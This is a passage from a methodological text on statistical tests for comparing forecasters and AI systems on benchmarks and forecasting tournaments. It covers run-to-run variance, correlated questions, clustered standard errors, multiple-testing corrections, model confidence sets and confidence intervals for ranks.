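The short windows remove the estimation noise. The error from estimating parameters on R observations is roughly proportional to 1/√R, while the chance variation in an average of w forecasts is roughly proportional to 1/√w. With 200 observations for estimation and 200 forecasts in the average, the two are of similar size. With only 20 forecasts, the chance variation is about three times as large as the estimation error. As the window shrinks further relative to the estimation sample, the estimation error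 becomes negligible by comparison.

Demetrescu and colleagues simulated equally good models under several estimation procedures, with between 50 and 400 forecasts. Both tests should reject 5% of the time:

| How the forecasters estimated their models | Diebold–Mariano test | Robust test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 4–7% | 2–10% |
| Lasso and ridge regression (which shrink coefficients towards zero) | 9–28% | 1–16% |
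| Instrumental variables (for predictors correlated with the error) | 15–46% | 4–19% |

The ordinary test did well with least squares, as theory predicts when fitting and scoring use the same loss. It did worst when the test period was long relative to the estimation sample. "Robust" is relative here, since 19% is still almost four times the intended rate.

The robust test also has a slightly different null hypothesis, that the expected difference is zero at every point in time. A rejection therefore means that one forecaster was better at some stage, but not necessarily overall. In one simulation with 400 forecasts, one model was better early on and the other was better later. The robust test rejected equality about 34% of the time, and the ordinary test 3%. When one model was better throughout, the ordinary test was more powerful.

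These simulations involved regressions, not language models. The theory also assumes that each forecaster's estimates approach fixed ideal values quickly enough, which an outsider cannot check for a commercial AI system.

### When an AI system answers differently each time

A language model's average score depends on which questions the organisers ask and, because its answers vary, on how the run happens to go. Suppose the questions are independent and the model answers each of n questions K times in separate runs. The variance of its average score is

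(V_questions + V_runs/K) / n.

V_questions is the variance of the model's expected score across questions, and V_runs is the variance of its score between runs on the same question, averaged over questions. More runs per question reduce only the V_runs/K part, while more questions reduce both parts.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of a benchmark's questions and a 50% chance on the other half. Its expected accuracy is 70%. The expected scores lie 0.2 either side of that average, so V_questions is 0.04. V_runs is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.17. The standard errors are then:

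| Questions | Runs per question | Total answers | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.4 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.0 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.3 |

Ten runs nearly halve the standard error, but no number of runs can bring it below 2 points. Asking 400 questions once gives slightly more precision than asking 100 questions ten times, and it takes 400 answers instead of 1,000. Repeating questions is still useful when new ones are hard to get. If the claim is only about these 100 questions, V_questions drops out, and enough runs can make the standard error arbitrarily small.

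The same formula applies to score differences. In the earlier example of two forecasters with 100 questions, the differences had a variance of 0.01, and a lead of 0.015 gave t = 1.5. If 0.002 of that variance came from differences between runs, unlimited runs per question would raise t only to 1.68, assuming the lead stayed the same. With a single run per question, the ordinary standard error already includes both sources of variation, so the analyst doesn't need to add anything for randomness between runs.

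Averaging the scores of several runs can give a different result from scoring their average forecast. If two runs give 60% and 80% and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. A bot that submits the average forecast, 70%, scores 0.09. Submitting the average is a different method from submitting a single run, and its Brier score is always at least as good as the average of the single runs' scores.

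The prompt and settings are also part of the method. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) ranked 57 models on choosing the intended meaning of a word in context. They keep separate rankings for each prompt and consider comparisons fair only between models using similar reasoning effort. The best models scored around 95%, and paired tests could not distinguish the top three model families. Yet an earlier study they cite found that changing the prompt template moved scores by about five points, though with older models.

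### When the system changes during the contest

Repeated runs cannot correct for an update. Suppose a bot trails its rival by 0.01 in Brier score over 200 questions, its developer installs a new model, and it then leads by 0.03 over the next 100. Its average lead over all 300 questions is 0.003, which describes neither version. An analyst who knows the date of the update can test the last 100 questions separately, although the standard error will be about 1.7 times as large as with all 300, or include the update as a predictor in a Giacomini–White regression. If the developer changed the model without renaming it or announcing the change, a moving average of the score differences may show when the bot improved, but not why.

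What a significant result establishes therefore depends on what stayed fixed and what varied:

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| A's forecasts were better than B's | A Diebold–Mariano test on the forecasts as submitted, whoever or whatever made them |
| This version of A is better than this version of B | The same test, with both versions and their settings fixed throughout; repeated runs add precision |
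| A's method is better than B's | A comparison across many refitted or retrained versions, with estimation errors counted as part of performance |
| A's model would be better with ideal parameters | West's approach, the Clark–West adjustment for nested models, or the robust test when the estimation details are secret |

Even a significant lead for GreeneiBot2 in the Metaculus tournament would have supported only the first claim. To extend that claim to the current bot, we would need to know that its builder had not changed the bot during the season. We would need results from several versions to extend it to the builder's method.

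## What happens to the test when questions are correlated?

In 2024 Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with clade I mpox, one form of the mpox virus, before 1 January 2025. Each country was a separate question, but the answers were correlated because most depended on how far the outbreak spread. A forecaster who judged that correctly would do well on most of the 15. A t-test that assumes independent questions counts that one good judgement, or lucky guess, up to 15 times. This makes the standard error too small, so the analyst finds significant differences too often.

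### Correlated outcomes and correlated score differences

The test uses score differences, so correlation between outcomes matters only if it carries over to them. Write a_i and b_i for the two forecasters' probabilities on question i, and y_i for the outcome (1 or 0). The difference in Brier score is

d_i = (a_i − y_i)² − (b_i − y_i)² = a_i² − b_i² − 2y_i(a_i − b_i).

Once the forecasts are fixed, only the last term depends on chance, so the covariance between the differences on two questions is

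Cov(d_i, d_j) = 4(a_i − b_i)(a_j − b_j) Cov(y_i, y_j).

If A gives the higher probability on both questions, the differences in score are exactly as correlated as the outcomes. If A gives the higher probability on one and the lower on the other, the correlation has the opposite sign. If the two forecasters give the same probability on either question, the covariance is zero.

Suppose A says 10% for every country and B says 30%. A's score is worse than B's by 0.32 for each country that confirms a case and better by 0.08 for each one that doesn't. Over the 15 questions, A finishes 4.8 behind if mpox reaches every country and 1.2 ahead if it reaches none, so the result depends almost entirely on the outbreak. Now suppose A says 10% for eight countries and 30% for the other seven, while B does the opposite. A then finishes 0.32 behind if mpox reaches every country and 0.08 ahead if it reaches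 none. The outbreak barely affects this comparison, even though the outcomes are just as correlated as before.

Score differences can also be correlated when outcomes are not. A bot with good access to company accounts might beat its rival on most questions about earnings, even if one company's results are independent of another's. If the questions are a sample from a wider population, the bot's average lead depends on how many earnings questions the organisers happened to ask.

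In practice, a lot of correlation can remain in the score differences. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020) compared OECD and IMF economic forecasts for many countries and found strong evidence that common shocks affected these differences across countries.

### How much correlated questions are worth

Suppose the questions come in clusters of m. Every score difference has variance σ², any two in the same cluster have correlation r, and different clusters are independent. The variance of a cluster's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of rσ² each:

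mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)r].

With n questions there are n/m clusters. Adding their variances and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average difference:

Var(d̄) = (σ²/n)[1 + (m − 1)r].

The term in brackets is the variance inflation, also called the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective number of questions, which is n if r is 0 and one per cluster if r is 1.

In the earlier example, B led A by 0.015 over 100 questions with a standard error of 0.010, so t was 1.5. If those questions came in 20 clusters of five with r = 0.3, the variance inflation would be 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The standard error would rise to 0.0148, t would fall to about 1.0, and the p-value would rise from 0.14 to 0.32. The 100 questions would carry as much information as 45 independent ones. If the two forecasters were equally good, an analyst who ignored the clusters would declare a significant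 difference about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

Asking more questions about the same events helps less and less. As m grows, the effective number of questions in a cluster approaches 1/r, which is 3.3 when r is 0.3. Twenty such clusters can never be worth more than 67 independent questions, so organisers who want more precision have to add questions on new topics.

When clusters differ in size, large ones contribute most to the inflation, so m should be the average size of the cluster to which a randomly chosen question belongs, rather than the plain average cluster size. Suppose 50 questions are unrelated and another 50 concern one election, again with r = 0.3. The plain average is about two questions per cluster, which gives an inflation of 1.3. The correct m is 25.5, which gives an inflation of 8.35, so the 100 questions are worth only about 12 independent ones. *Resolution Diagnostics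 for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the plain average for a benchmark with 14 subjects, and even so, the number of neighbouring pairs in the ranking that the data cannot separate rises from four to six out of nine after the correction.

### Clustered standard errors

An analyst rarely knows r, but can estimate its effect from the data. For each cluster, take the deviation of every score difference from the overall average and add them up. Then square these cluster totals, add the squares, take the square root and divide by n:

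SE = (1/n) √[Σ_c (Σ_{i in c} (d_i − d̄))²].

If the deviations in a cluster tend to have the same sign, they add up to a large total, which increases the standard error. Unrelated deviations partly cancel, so the standard error stays close to the ordinary one. The analyst has to decide which questions belong together, but doesn't have to assume that r is the same everywhere or that clusters are the same size.

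Social scientists developed this method, and Miller brought it to AI benchmarks in 2024. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage of text, or the same question in several languages. He calculated both standard errors for the scores of Anthropic models on three such benchmarks. Squaring the ratio gives the variance inflation, and hence the effective number of questions:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Effective number of questions |
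|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | About 1,030 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | About 2,890 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | About 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but far fewer effective questions for measuring these models' accuracy. Miller warned that Meta's published confidence intervals for its Llama 3 models are probably too narrow on reading-comprehension benchmarks, and he recommended reporting the number of clusters alongside the number of questions.

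These ratios apply to one model's score. A comparison of two models needs the clustered standard error of the differences, which may be inflated less because the effect of a passage that is hard for both models partly cancels out. Clustering can still make a significant lead insignificant. In Miller's invented example, Dreadnought leads Galleon by 2.7 percentage points on MGSM. His figures imply a paired standard error of about 1.0 point if the 2,500 questions are independent, which would make the lead clearly significant. Clustering the translations of each problem raises the standard error to 1.7, and the 95% interval then runs from 6.1 points in Dreadnought's favour to 0.7 in Galleon's.

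The threefold ratio comes from questions that share a passage, although *evalci* (2026), a software library that implements Miller's methods, attributes it to repeated answers to the same question. Repeated answers also form clusters, so a model that answers 100 questions ten times each supplies 100 clusters, not 1,000 independent answers.

A cluster bootstrap also accounts for correlated questions, by resampling whole clusters. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), a study of AI forecasts of world events, resamples events 10,000 times and keeps all the questions about an event together. Its held-out test set has 1,173 questions about 947 events. Because this is an average of only 1.2 questions per event, clustering probably reduces precision only slightly.

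Both methods become unreliable when there are few clusters, because the standard error then depends on only a few totals. With five independent clusters of equal size, normally distributed totals and two equally good forecasters, an analyst who uses the formula above with the usual threshold of 1.96 will find a significant difference about 15% of the time. Multiplying the standard error by √(5/4) and using the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which raises the threshold to 2.78, lowers the rate to 5%. With 20 clusters, the uncorrected rate is only about 7%.

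The bootstrap has the same weakness, since it can only resample the clusters in the data. If all five clusters favour A, every resample favours A too. Metaculus had this problem when resampling single questions. For a bot with a weighted total of only five questions, a t-test gave a 95% interval of −115 to 130 points, while a bootstrap gave −4 to 10.

Very uneven cluster sizes can make a test unreliable even when there are many clusters. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) simulated regressions with 50 clusters whose sizes matched the number of companies incorporated in each American state. Some cluster bootstraps rejected true null hypotheses far too often. Methods based on the jackknife, which recalculates the estimate with one cluster left out at a time, were much more reliable. These simulations estimated the effect of a treatment, which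 is harder than averaging score differences, but a tournament with half its questions on one election has similarly uneven clusters.

### Averaging by date

Clustered standard errors also assume that different clusters are independent. Questions about mpox, travel restrictions and vaccine makers' share prices might look like three clusters, but one outbreak could affect the answers to all of them. Merging them into one cluster is safer but leaves fewer clusters.

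When forecasters make many forecasts on each of many dates, the analyst can average the score differences on each date and apply the Diebold–Mariano test to the resulting series, without having to decide which questions belong together. Each date contributes a single number, however strongly its questions are correlated. *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data* (Qu, Timmermann and Zhu, 2023) shows that the test works for any pattern of correlation within dates, provided that correlation between dates fades quickly enough and there are many dates.

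Crosier used this method in his study of the Kalshi temperature markets. His data contain 7,590 combinations of city and day, but averaging across cities leaves only about 1,700 dates. That was enough to confirm that the market beat the best public forecast, but the evidence that it beat a weighted combination of all the public forecasts was weaker. In the last comparison, made on the morning of the day being forecast, the market's typical error was 3.0% smaller than the combination's, which was significant only at the 10% level. When Crosier included the thinly traded markets he had screened out, the difference shrank to 0.7% and was not significant.

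Averaging by date can change what the test measures. Crosier has only New York and Chicago for 2022 but seven cities for most of 2025 and 2026. Each date counts equally in the daily series, so a New York forecast from 2022 has more weight than one from 2026. This matters because the market's advantage was large in Chicago and small in Miami. To count every forecast equally, an analyst can add up the differences on each date instead of averaging them, then divide the total across all dates by the number of forecasts.

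Qu and colleagues also simulated what happens when the analyst gets the correlation wrong. They gave two equally accurate forecasters 50 or 100 series to predict, such as growth in 50 countries. The series fell into clusters, each with its own shocks, and in some simulations a global shock linked all the clusters. All the tests should have rejected equality 5% of the time:

| Test | Independent clusters | Clusters linked by a global shock |
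|---|---|---|
| Assumes that all series are independent | Typically over 40% with 50 series and over 70% with 100 (five clusters) | Higher still |
| t-test on the average of each cluster | About 5% | 15–20% with five clusters, 27–29% with ten |
| t-test on the average of each block of time | About 5% | About 5% |

The test that assumes independence was as unreliable with 1,000 dates as with 50, because longer series don't make the countries any less correlated. The t-test on cluster averages did worse with ten clusters than with five. It treats the averages as independent even though the global shock affects them all. Qu and colleagues could fix this problem by estimating the correlation between clusters and removing it first, but this reduced the test's power in some simulations.

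The time-block test in the last row divides the period into five or ten consecutive blocks, averages all the score differences within each block, and applies an ordinary t-test to the block averages. It doesn't require an estimate of correlation, but the blocks must be long enough to be nearly independent of one another. The threshold is higher, at 2.78 with five blocks and 2.26 with ten, but in the simulations the test still had at least as much power as the other tests with accurate error rates.

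None of this helps with the mpox questions, which all had the same deadline. Averaging by date would leave a single number, from which we can't estimate a standard error. Qu and colleagues have a test for a single date, but it tests whether the forecasters were equally accurate given the shocks that occurred. In their simulations, it had the right error rate when the same shocks affected both forecasters' errors and the gaps between the forecasts went in different directions for different series. This resembles the case of the forecasters who swapped 10% and 30% between countries, but not that of the pair who disagreed in the same direction everywhere. For that pair, we would need another outbreak to tell whether the winner had been skilful or lucky.

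### Correlation between dates

Averaging by date does not remove any correlation between one date and the next. Newey–West standard errors allow for this correlation, giving less weight to longer lags. A block bootstrap also allows for it, by resampling runs of consecutive dates. Crosier used ten-day blocks for his confidence bands. A ten-day block contains nine pairs of neighbouring days but only one pair nine days apart, so the block bootstrap also gives less weight to distant correlations, with nearly the same weights as Newey–West. Both methods therefore underestimate the standard error when positive correlation lasts much longer than the chosen block or number of lags. Longer blocks capture more of the correlation, but there are fewer of them, so the analyst may again have too few clusters.

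Coroneo and Iacone measured how badly this can go wrong. In their simulations, the outcome depends on a constant and on a predictor that changes over time. One forecaster uses the predictor and ignores the constant, and the other does the reverse. The more slowly the predictor moves, the longer each forecaster's good and bad spells last. Persistence is the correlation between one value of the predictor and the next. With 50 forecasts, three lags and a 5% test, they found:

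| Persistence of the predictor | Equality rejected when the forecasters are equally accurate | Equality rejected when one is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 12% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 31% | 26% |
| 0.99 | 80% | 79% |

Up to a persistence of 0.75, the test mainly loses power. Correlation causes only part of that loss, because the score differences also become more variable as persistence rises. At 0.9 the test is useless, because it rejects equality more often when the forecasters are equally accurate than when one of them is better. At 0.99 it nearly always rejects equality, whether or not the forecasters are equally accurate. Fifty observations of such a slow process may contain only one long swing, which the test counts as a lasting advantage.

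Using more lags only partly fixes the problem. When Coroneo and Iacone included all the lags, the false rejection rate at a persistence of 0.9 fell from 31% to 18%, but the power with no persistence fell from 87% to 65%. With four lags and twice as many forecasts (100), the false rejection rate at a persistence of 0.9 was still 26%.

Coroneo and Iacone then compared two forecasts of euro-area inflation over 44 quarters, one from a simple statistical model and the other a constant 2%, the central bank's target. Two quarters ahead, the model's average squared error was 0.35, against 1.42 for the constant. The constant forecast was too high for years at a time, so the score differences were strongly correlated, at 0.83 from one quarter to the next. The model's lead was significant at the 5% level only under settings of the test that they discarded or warned against. It can therefore be harder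 to show a significant lead over a poor forecast with persistent errors than over a good one. They recommend checking the score differences for strong persistence before running the test, although the standard check has little power in samples this short.

### Setting the weights in advance

All these methods estimate correlation from the results, so they need many clusters or many dates, and a tournament that lasts three months may have neither. In September 2024 Metaculus proposed having the organisers set weights by judgement. An independent question has a weight of 1. A repeated question has a weight of ½ the second time, ⅓ the third time, and so on. Each question in a group of N logically related ones, such as whether GDP growth will exceed 2% and whether it will exceed 4%, has the weight

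log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1).

The analyst then calculates a weighted average score and a weighted standard deviation, and divides the standard deviation by the square root of the total weight to get the standard error. In the tournament Metaculus analysed, about 60% of questions had weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

The formula implies a correlation, even though Metaculus did not derive it from one. If all questions came in groups of N, they would all have the same weight, and the variance would be inflated by 1 divided by that weight. Setting this equal to 1 + (N − 1)r gives

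r = [(N + 1)/log₂(N + 1) − 1]/(N − 1).

| Questions in the group | Weight of each | Total weight | Implied correlation | Total weight if r were always 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.89 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.88 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.41 | 0.30 | 2.40 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.21 | 2.88 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 5.93 | 0.16 | 3.22 |

This pattern is hard to defend for small groups. Adding a second question raises the total weight by only 0.06, but adding a third raises it by 0.44. With any constant positive correlation, each new question would add less than the one before. The formula also gives a group of one a weight of 0.5, so Metaculus needs a separate rule to give independent questions a weight of 1.

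A correlation of 0.89 is also implausibly high for most pairs. If GDP growth has a 60% chance of exceeding 2% and a 10% chance of exceeding 4%, the correlation between the two outcomes is 0.27. If one forecaster gives higher probabilities on both questions, the score differences have the same correlation, and the pair counts as 1.57 independent questions instead of 1.06. For the correlation to reach 0.89, the thresholds would have to be much closer together, with growth having, say, a 50% chance of exceeding one and a 44% chance of exceeding the other.

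A correlation that falls as groups get larger is easier to justify. A long list of countries may span several continents, and a long list of thresholds may cover a wider range, so the average pair of questions is less alike. But the formula uses only the number of questions, so it would give the 15 mpox questions a total weight of 3.75 whether the countries were neighbours or on different continents. If r were 0.5, their total weight should be only 1.9.

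Metaculus's own example of a large group, 64 questions on which team will win a basketball championship, shows how much the type of group matters. Only one team can win, so the outcomes are slightly negatively correlated. If every team has an equal chance and each forecaster's probabilities add up to 100%, then with the forecasts held fixed, the average correlation between score differences is almost exactly zero. Considering only the randomness in the outcomes, the group should therefore get a total weight of nearly 64 rather than six. However, a forecaster's general knowledge of basketball could still link the questions.

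For pairs, the formula's errors are probably conservative, because weights that are too low widen the confidence interval. Organisers can also publish the weights before anyone knows the outcomes, so they cannot choose weights that favour a preferred result. Metaculus acknowledges that the degree of correlation is often subjective and that its weights do not capture the full covariance between questions. A simple improvement would be to choose a plausible correlation r for each type of group and give each question in a group of N the weight 1/[1 + (N − 1)r].

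Weights change the average score as well as its standard error. One of Metaculus's own bots scored very badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms. Those three counted as 1.5 questions in the weighted ranking, and the bot rose from 13th to 6th place. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th. If a forecaster's expected lead is the same on every question, giving less weight to correlated questions makes the average more precise. If the lead depends on the topic, the weights also move the result away from the lead on the average question and towards the lead on the average topic, and the organisers have to decide which to reward.

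Metaculus checked its weighted t-test against a weighted bootstrap and found similar results for bots with many questions. This suggests that the fat tails in the scores don't distort the t-test much for those bots, but it doesn't test the weights, because both methods use the same ones.

### When everything is significant

Very large samples make correlation easy to overlook because they produce tiny p-values. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, tested 24 methods of forecasting monthly sales on an online marketplace for technical repair and installation work. These included the company's existing method, which takes sales from the same month of the previous year and adjusts them for recent momentum. For the market's total sales, there were 126 forecast errors per method, and no method was significantly better than the company's. For 1,887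 individual customers, there were 66,068 errors, and 19 methods were significantly better, nearly all with p-values below 0.0001.

The 66,068 errors are far from independent, because a change in demand can affect thousands of customers in the same month. They fall in 25 calendar months, about 2,640 per month. With clusters that large, a correlation of only 0.01 between the score differences of any two customers in the same month would multiply the variance by 27 and the standard error by more than five. The errors would then provide only as much information as about 2,400 independent ones.

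Correlation between customers in the same month had made the original p-values unreliable, so Islam and Mohammed averaged the score differences across customers within each month and ran the test again on the 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods remained significantly better than the company's.

The check also helps explain why the two levels gave different results. Islam and Mohammed attribute the many significant results to the number of errors pooled, and warn that in a large enough panel everything becomes significant. But the number of errors can't be the whole explanation, because 25 monthly averages were enough to detect the leads on individual customers, while 126 errors were not enough to detect any on total sales. Adding up sales across customers also smooths out the irregular purchases that separate good methods from bad ones, and on total sales the company's method ranked second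 of the 19 tested.

Even the monthly averages are not fully independent. Each method forecast the next six months at each of eight cutoff dates, spaced three months apart. A method that got the trend wrong at one cutoff could be wrong for six months in a row. The test allows for some correlation between neighbouring months, but it has to estimate that correlation from only 25 values.

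## How does testing change when many entrants are ranked?

A leaderboard with ten entrants contains 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and an analyst tested every pair at the 5% level, about two pairs would differ significantly on average. These false positives tend to come in groups, because one lucky entrant can beat several others at once. Even so, the chance of at least one false positive is 63% if the scores are normally distributed with equal standard errors. The 173 bots in the Metaculus tournament make 14,878 pairs, of which about 744 would differ significantly by luck if all the bots were equally good.

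The leader of a large field has usually been lucky. If ten equally good entrants have independent errors, the luckiest beats the average by about 1.5 standard errors. The gap grows to about 2.5 with 100 entrants and 2.7 with 173. Luck that all entrants share moves every score equally, so the standard error here includes only the luck that differs between entrants.

The scoring is zero-sum, so the average bot's score is zero. GreeneiBot2 scored 18.90 points, about ten standard errors above that. Luck can't explain so large a lead over the average bot, but it can easily explain why GreeneiBot2 finished ahead of the other good bots.

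### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 45 pairs, a difference is significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/45 = 0.0011, which requires a gap of 3.26 standard errors instead of 1.96. This keeps the probability of at least one false positive, called the familywise error rate, at or below 5%. The limit holds however the tests are correlated, but the correction is often stricter than necessary.

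Holm's method gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never finds fewer differences. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all the differences declared significant. The analyst compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/m, finds the largest k that passes, and declares that difference and all those with smaller p-values significant. Suppose ten bots are each tested against the same baseline. The seven smallest p-values are in the table, and the other three are above 0.2:

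| k | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 |
| 4 | 0.0120 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 |
| 5 | 0.0180 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |
| 6 | 0.0280 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 |
| 7 | 0.0410 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.0350 |

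Without a correction, seven bots differ significantly from the baseline. Benjamini–Hochberg leaves six, Holm three and Bonferroni one.

The right choice depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Someone announcing a champion needs to limit the chance of any false claim, while someone screening a large batch, such as 527 tests of forecasts against market prices, can usually accept that about one finding in twenty is false. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively correlated in a particular way. Comparisons with a shared baseline often come close to this because the baseline's luck affects them all in the same direction, but comparisons between all pairs on a leaderboard may not. Dividing the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests, makes the method valid under any correlation. This sum is about 2.9 for ten tests.

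### Does anything beat the benchmark?

Forecasting models often resemble one another, and the corrections above make no use of this. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, developed a test that does. His null hypothesis is that even the best of the models tried is no more accurate than a benchmark chosen in advance. The analyst

1. calculates each model's average advantage over the benchmark and notes the largest;
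2. redraws the dates at random, in blocks if neighbouring dates are correlated, using the same dates for every model;
3. recalculates each model's advantage, subtracts its original advantage so that the null hypothesis holds, and notes the largest result;
4. repeats the redrawing many times, and takes as the p-value the share of these results that are at least as large as the original one.

Each resample uses the same dates for every model, so the scores of two nearly identical models rise and fall together, and adding the second model barely changes the correction for comparing many models.

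As an example, White searched for models that could predict daily returns on the S&P 500 share index. He took 29 indicators of the kind traders use and built a model from every combination of three, which gave 3,654 models. Over 758 days, the best model predicted the market's direction 54.7% of the time, against 50.8% for the benchmark. A test that treated it as the only model tried gave a p-value of 0.0036, while the reality check gave 0.204. When White judged the models by squared error instead, a different model came first, with a p-value of 0.107 when tested alone and 0.367 under the reality check.

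A Bonferroni correction would have multiplied the p-value of 0.0036 by 3,654, the number of models, and capped the result at 1. The reality check gives 0.204, a much less severe correction, because the models overlap so heavily. About 63 independent attempts would have raised 0.0036 to the same value.

Peter Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability addresses a weakness in White's reality check. White's calculation assumes every model is exactly as good as the benchmark, even those that are plainly worse, so adding many bad, erratic models raises the p-value of a good one. Hansen divides each model's advantage by its own standard error, which makes erratic models count for less. When he simulates luck, he also leaves models that are far behind the benchmark (about 1.75 standard errors with 100 forecasts) at their observed deficit.

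Both tests share the Diebold–Mariano test's problem with nested and overlapping models. Corradi and colleagues extend their remedy by adding separate random noise to each comparison with the benchmark. In their simulations, the extended test had more accurate error rates than Hansen's test and similar power.

### The model confidence set

A leaderboard often has no natural benchmark, and its readers want to know which entrants could be the best. *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) shows how to construct a set of entrants designed to contain the best one with a chosen probability, just as a confidence interval is designed to contain a true value.

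The procedure starts with all the entrants and tests whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects equality, the analyst removes the worst entrant and tests the rest again. This repeats until the test fails to reject equality, and the remaining entrants form the final set.

In one version of the test, the analyst subtracts the average score of the current set from each entrant's score and divides by the standard error of that difference. The largest of these ratios is the test statistic, and the entrant with that ratio is the one to remove. The analyst uses a bootstrap to estimate how large the statistic would be by chance if the entrants were equally good. The test and the removal rule have to match because, as Hansen and colleagues point out, evidence that the entrants differ does not always show which one is worse.

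Suppose five bots answer 400 independent questions. Their average Brier scores are 0.160 for A, 0.163 for B, 0.166 for C, 0.178 for D and 0.184 for E. Leaving aside the luck they all share, each average has a standard error of 0.005. At the 5% level, the procedure runs as follows:

| Round | Bots in the set | Average score | Worst bot's gap to the average | Statistic | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
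| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.1702 | 0.0138 (E) | 3.09 | 0.005 | Remove E |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | 0.1668 | 0.0113 (D) | 2.60 | 0.019 | Remove D |
| 3 | A, B, C | 0.1630 | 0.0030 (C) | 0.73 | 0.65 | Stop |

The 95% model confidence set is A, B and C. Testing all ten pairs with Bonferroni or Holm would not have separated D from A, which are 2.55 standard errors apart. With only 100 questions, the standard errors would double, the p-value in round 1 would be about 0.3, and all five bots would stay in the set. A large set is therefore a sign of uninformative data, and its members may not be equally good.

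Each bot also gets its own p-value, the largest from any round up to and including the one in which it would leave. E has 0.005 and D has 0.019, so a 99% set would contain D but not E. If the p-value in round 2 had been 0.003, D's own p-value would have been 0.005, because D can't leave before E does. A bot's p-value is not the probability that it is the best.

Errors don't accumulate over the rounds of this procedure, unlike in most repeated testing. With enough data, the procedure removes all the inferior entrants before it removes any of the best ones. Once only equally good entrants remain, the test wrongly rejects equality at most 5% of the time, and the procedure stops if the test doesn't reject. After a wrong rejection, later rounds may remove more good entrants, but the set has already lost one of the best, so these removals don't raise the error rate.

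Hansen and colleagues used the method to settle a dispute about forecasting American inflation. Stock and Watson had found in 1999 that economic models beat a forecast of no change, but Atkeson and Ohanian had found in 2001 that they did not. The two pairs meant different things by "no change". The forecast that repeated last month's inflation rate was never in the model confidence set, while the one that repeated the past year's rate had the lowest squared error in the later, calmer half of the data.

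### Confidence intervals for ranks

The model confidence set concerns only first place. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) shows how to calculate how high or low any entrant's true rank could be. The method builds confidence intervals for the gaps between one entrant and each of the others, wide enough that all of them contain the true gaps at once 95% of the time. It then counts how many of the others are clearly better and how many are clearly worse. If two are clearly better and one is clearly worse in a field of ten, the entrant's rank is between 3 and 9.

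*csranks*, a software package for these methods (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024), accounts for the correlation between two entrants' scores when computing the standard error of the gap between them, as a paired test does.

An interval for one entrant chosen in advance can be narrower than intervals that must hold for the whole leaderboard together. For the five bots, a gap must exceed 0.0173 in the first case and 0.0193 in the second:

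| Bot | Average Brier score | Rank, if only this bot is of interest | Rank, if all five intervals must hold at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.160 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| B | 0.163 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| C | 0.166 | 1–4 | 1–5 |
| D | 0.178 | 2–5 | 1–5 |
| E | 0.184 | 4–5 | 3–5 |

The last column does not rule out first place for D, but the model confidence set does. Making valid statements about every position at once reduces statistical power.

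A simpler method is to resample the data many times, rank the entrants each time and report the range of ranks each entrant receives. The OECD's PISA study of school performance has reported such ranges. Mogstad and colleagues show that these ranges can miss the true rank too often when there are more than two entrants and some are close together. If all the entrants are equally good, the leader is ahead by luck. The resamples are drawn from the data that gave it a lucky score, so they rank it near the top too often.

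Longer leaderboards also make it harder to tell which entrants are better. Mogstad and colleagues ranked American areas by how well children from poor families do as adults. The ranking of the 50 most populous areas was informative, but the ranking of all areas was much less so. They also re-examined an experiment in the Seattle area that helped poor families move to neighbourhoods ranked in the top third of their county. Those neighbourhoods were not significantly better than the others, so the families may not have moved anywhere better.

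### Why the winner's score is too good

Even when the winner is the best entrant, its score probably overstates its skill, because entrants with good luck are more likely to win. If ten equally good bots each have a standard error of 0.005, the winner's Brier score will on average be 0.0077 better than its true score. The bias shrinks if one bot is so far ahead that it would win without luck.

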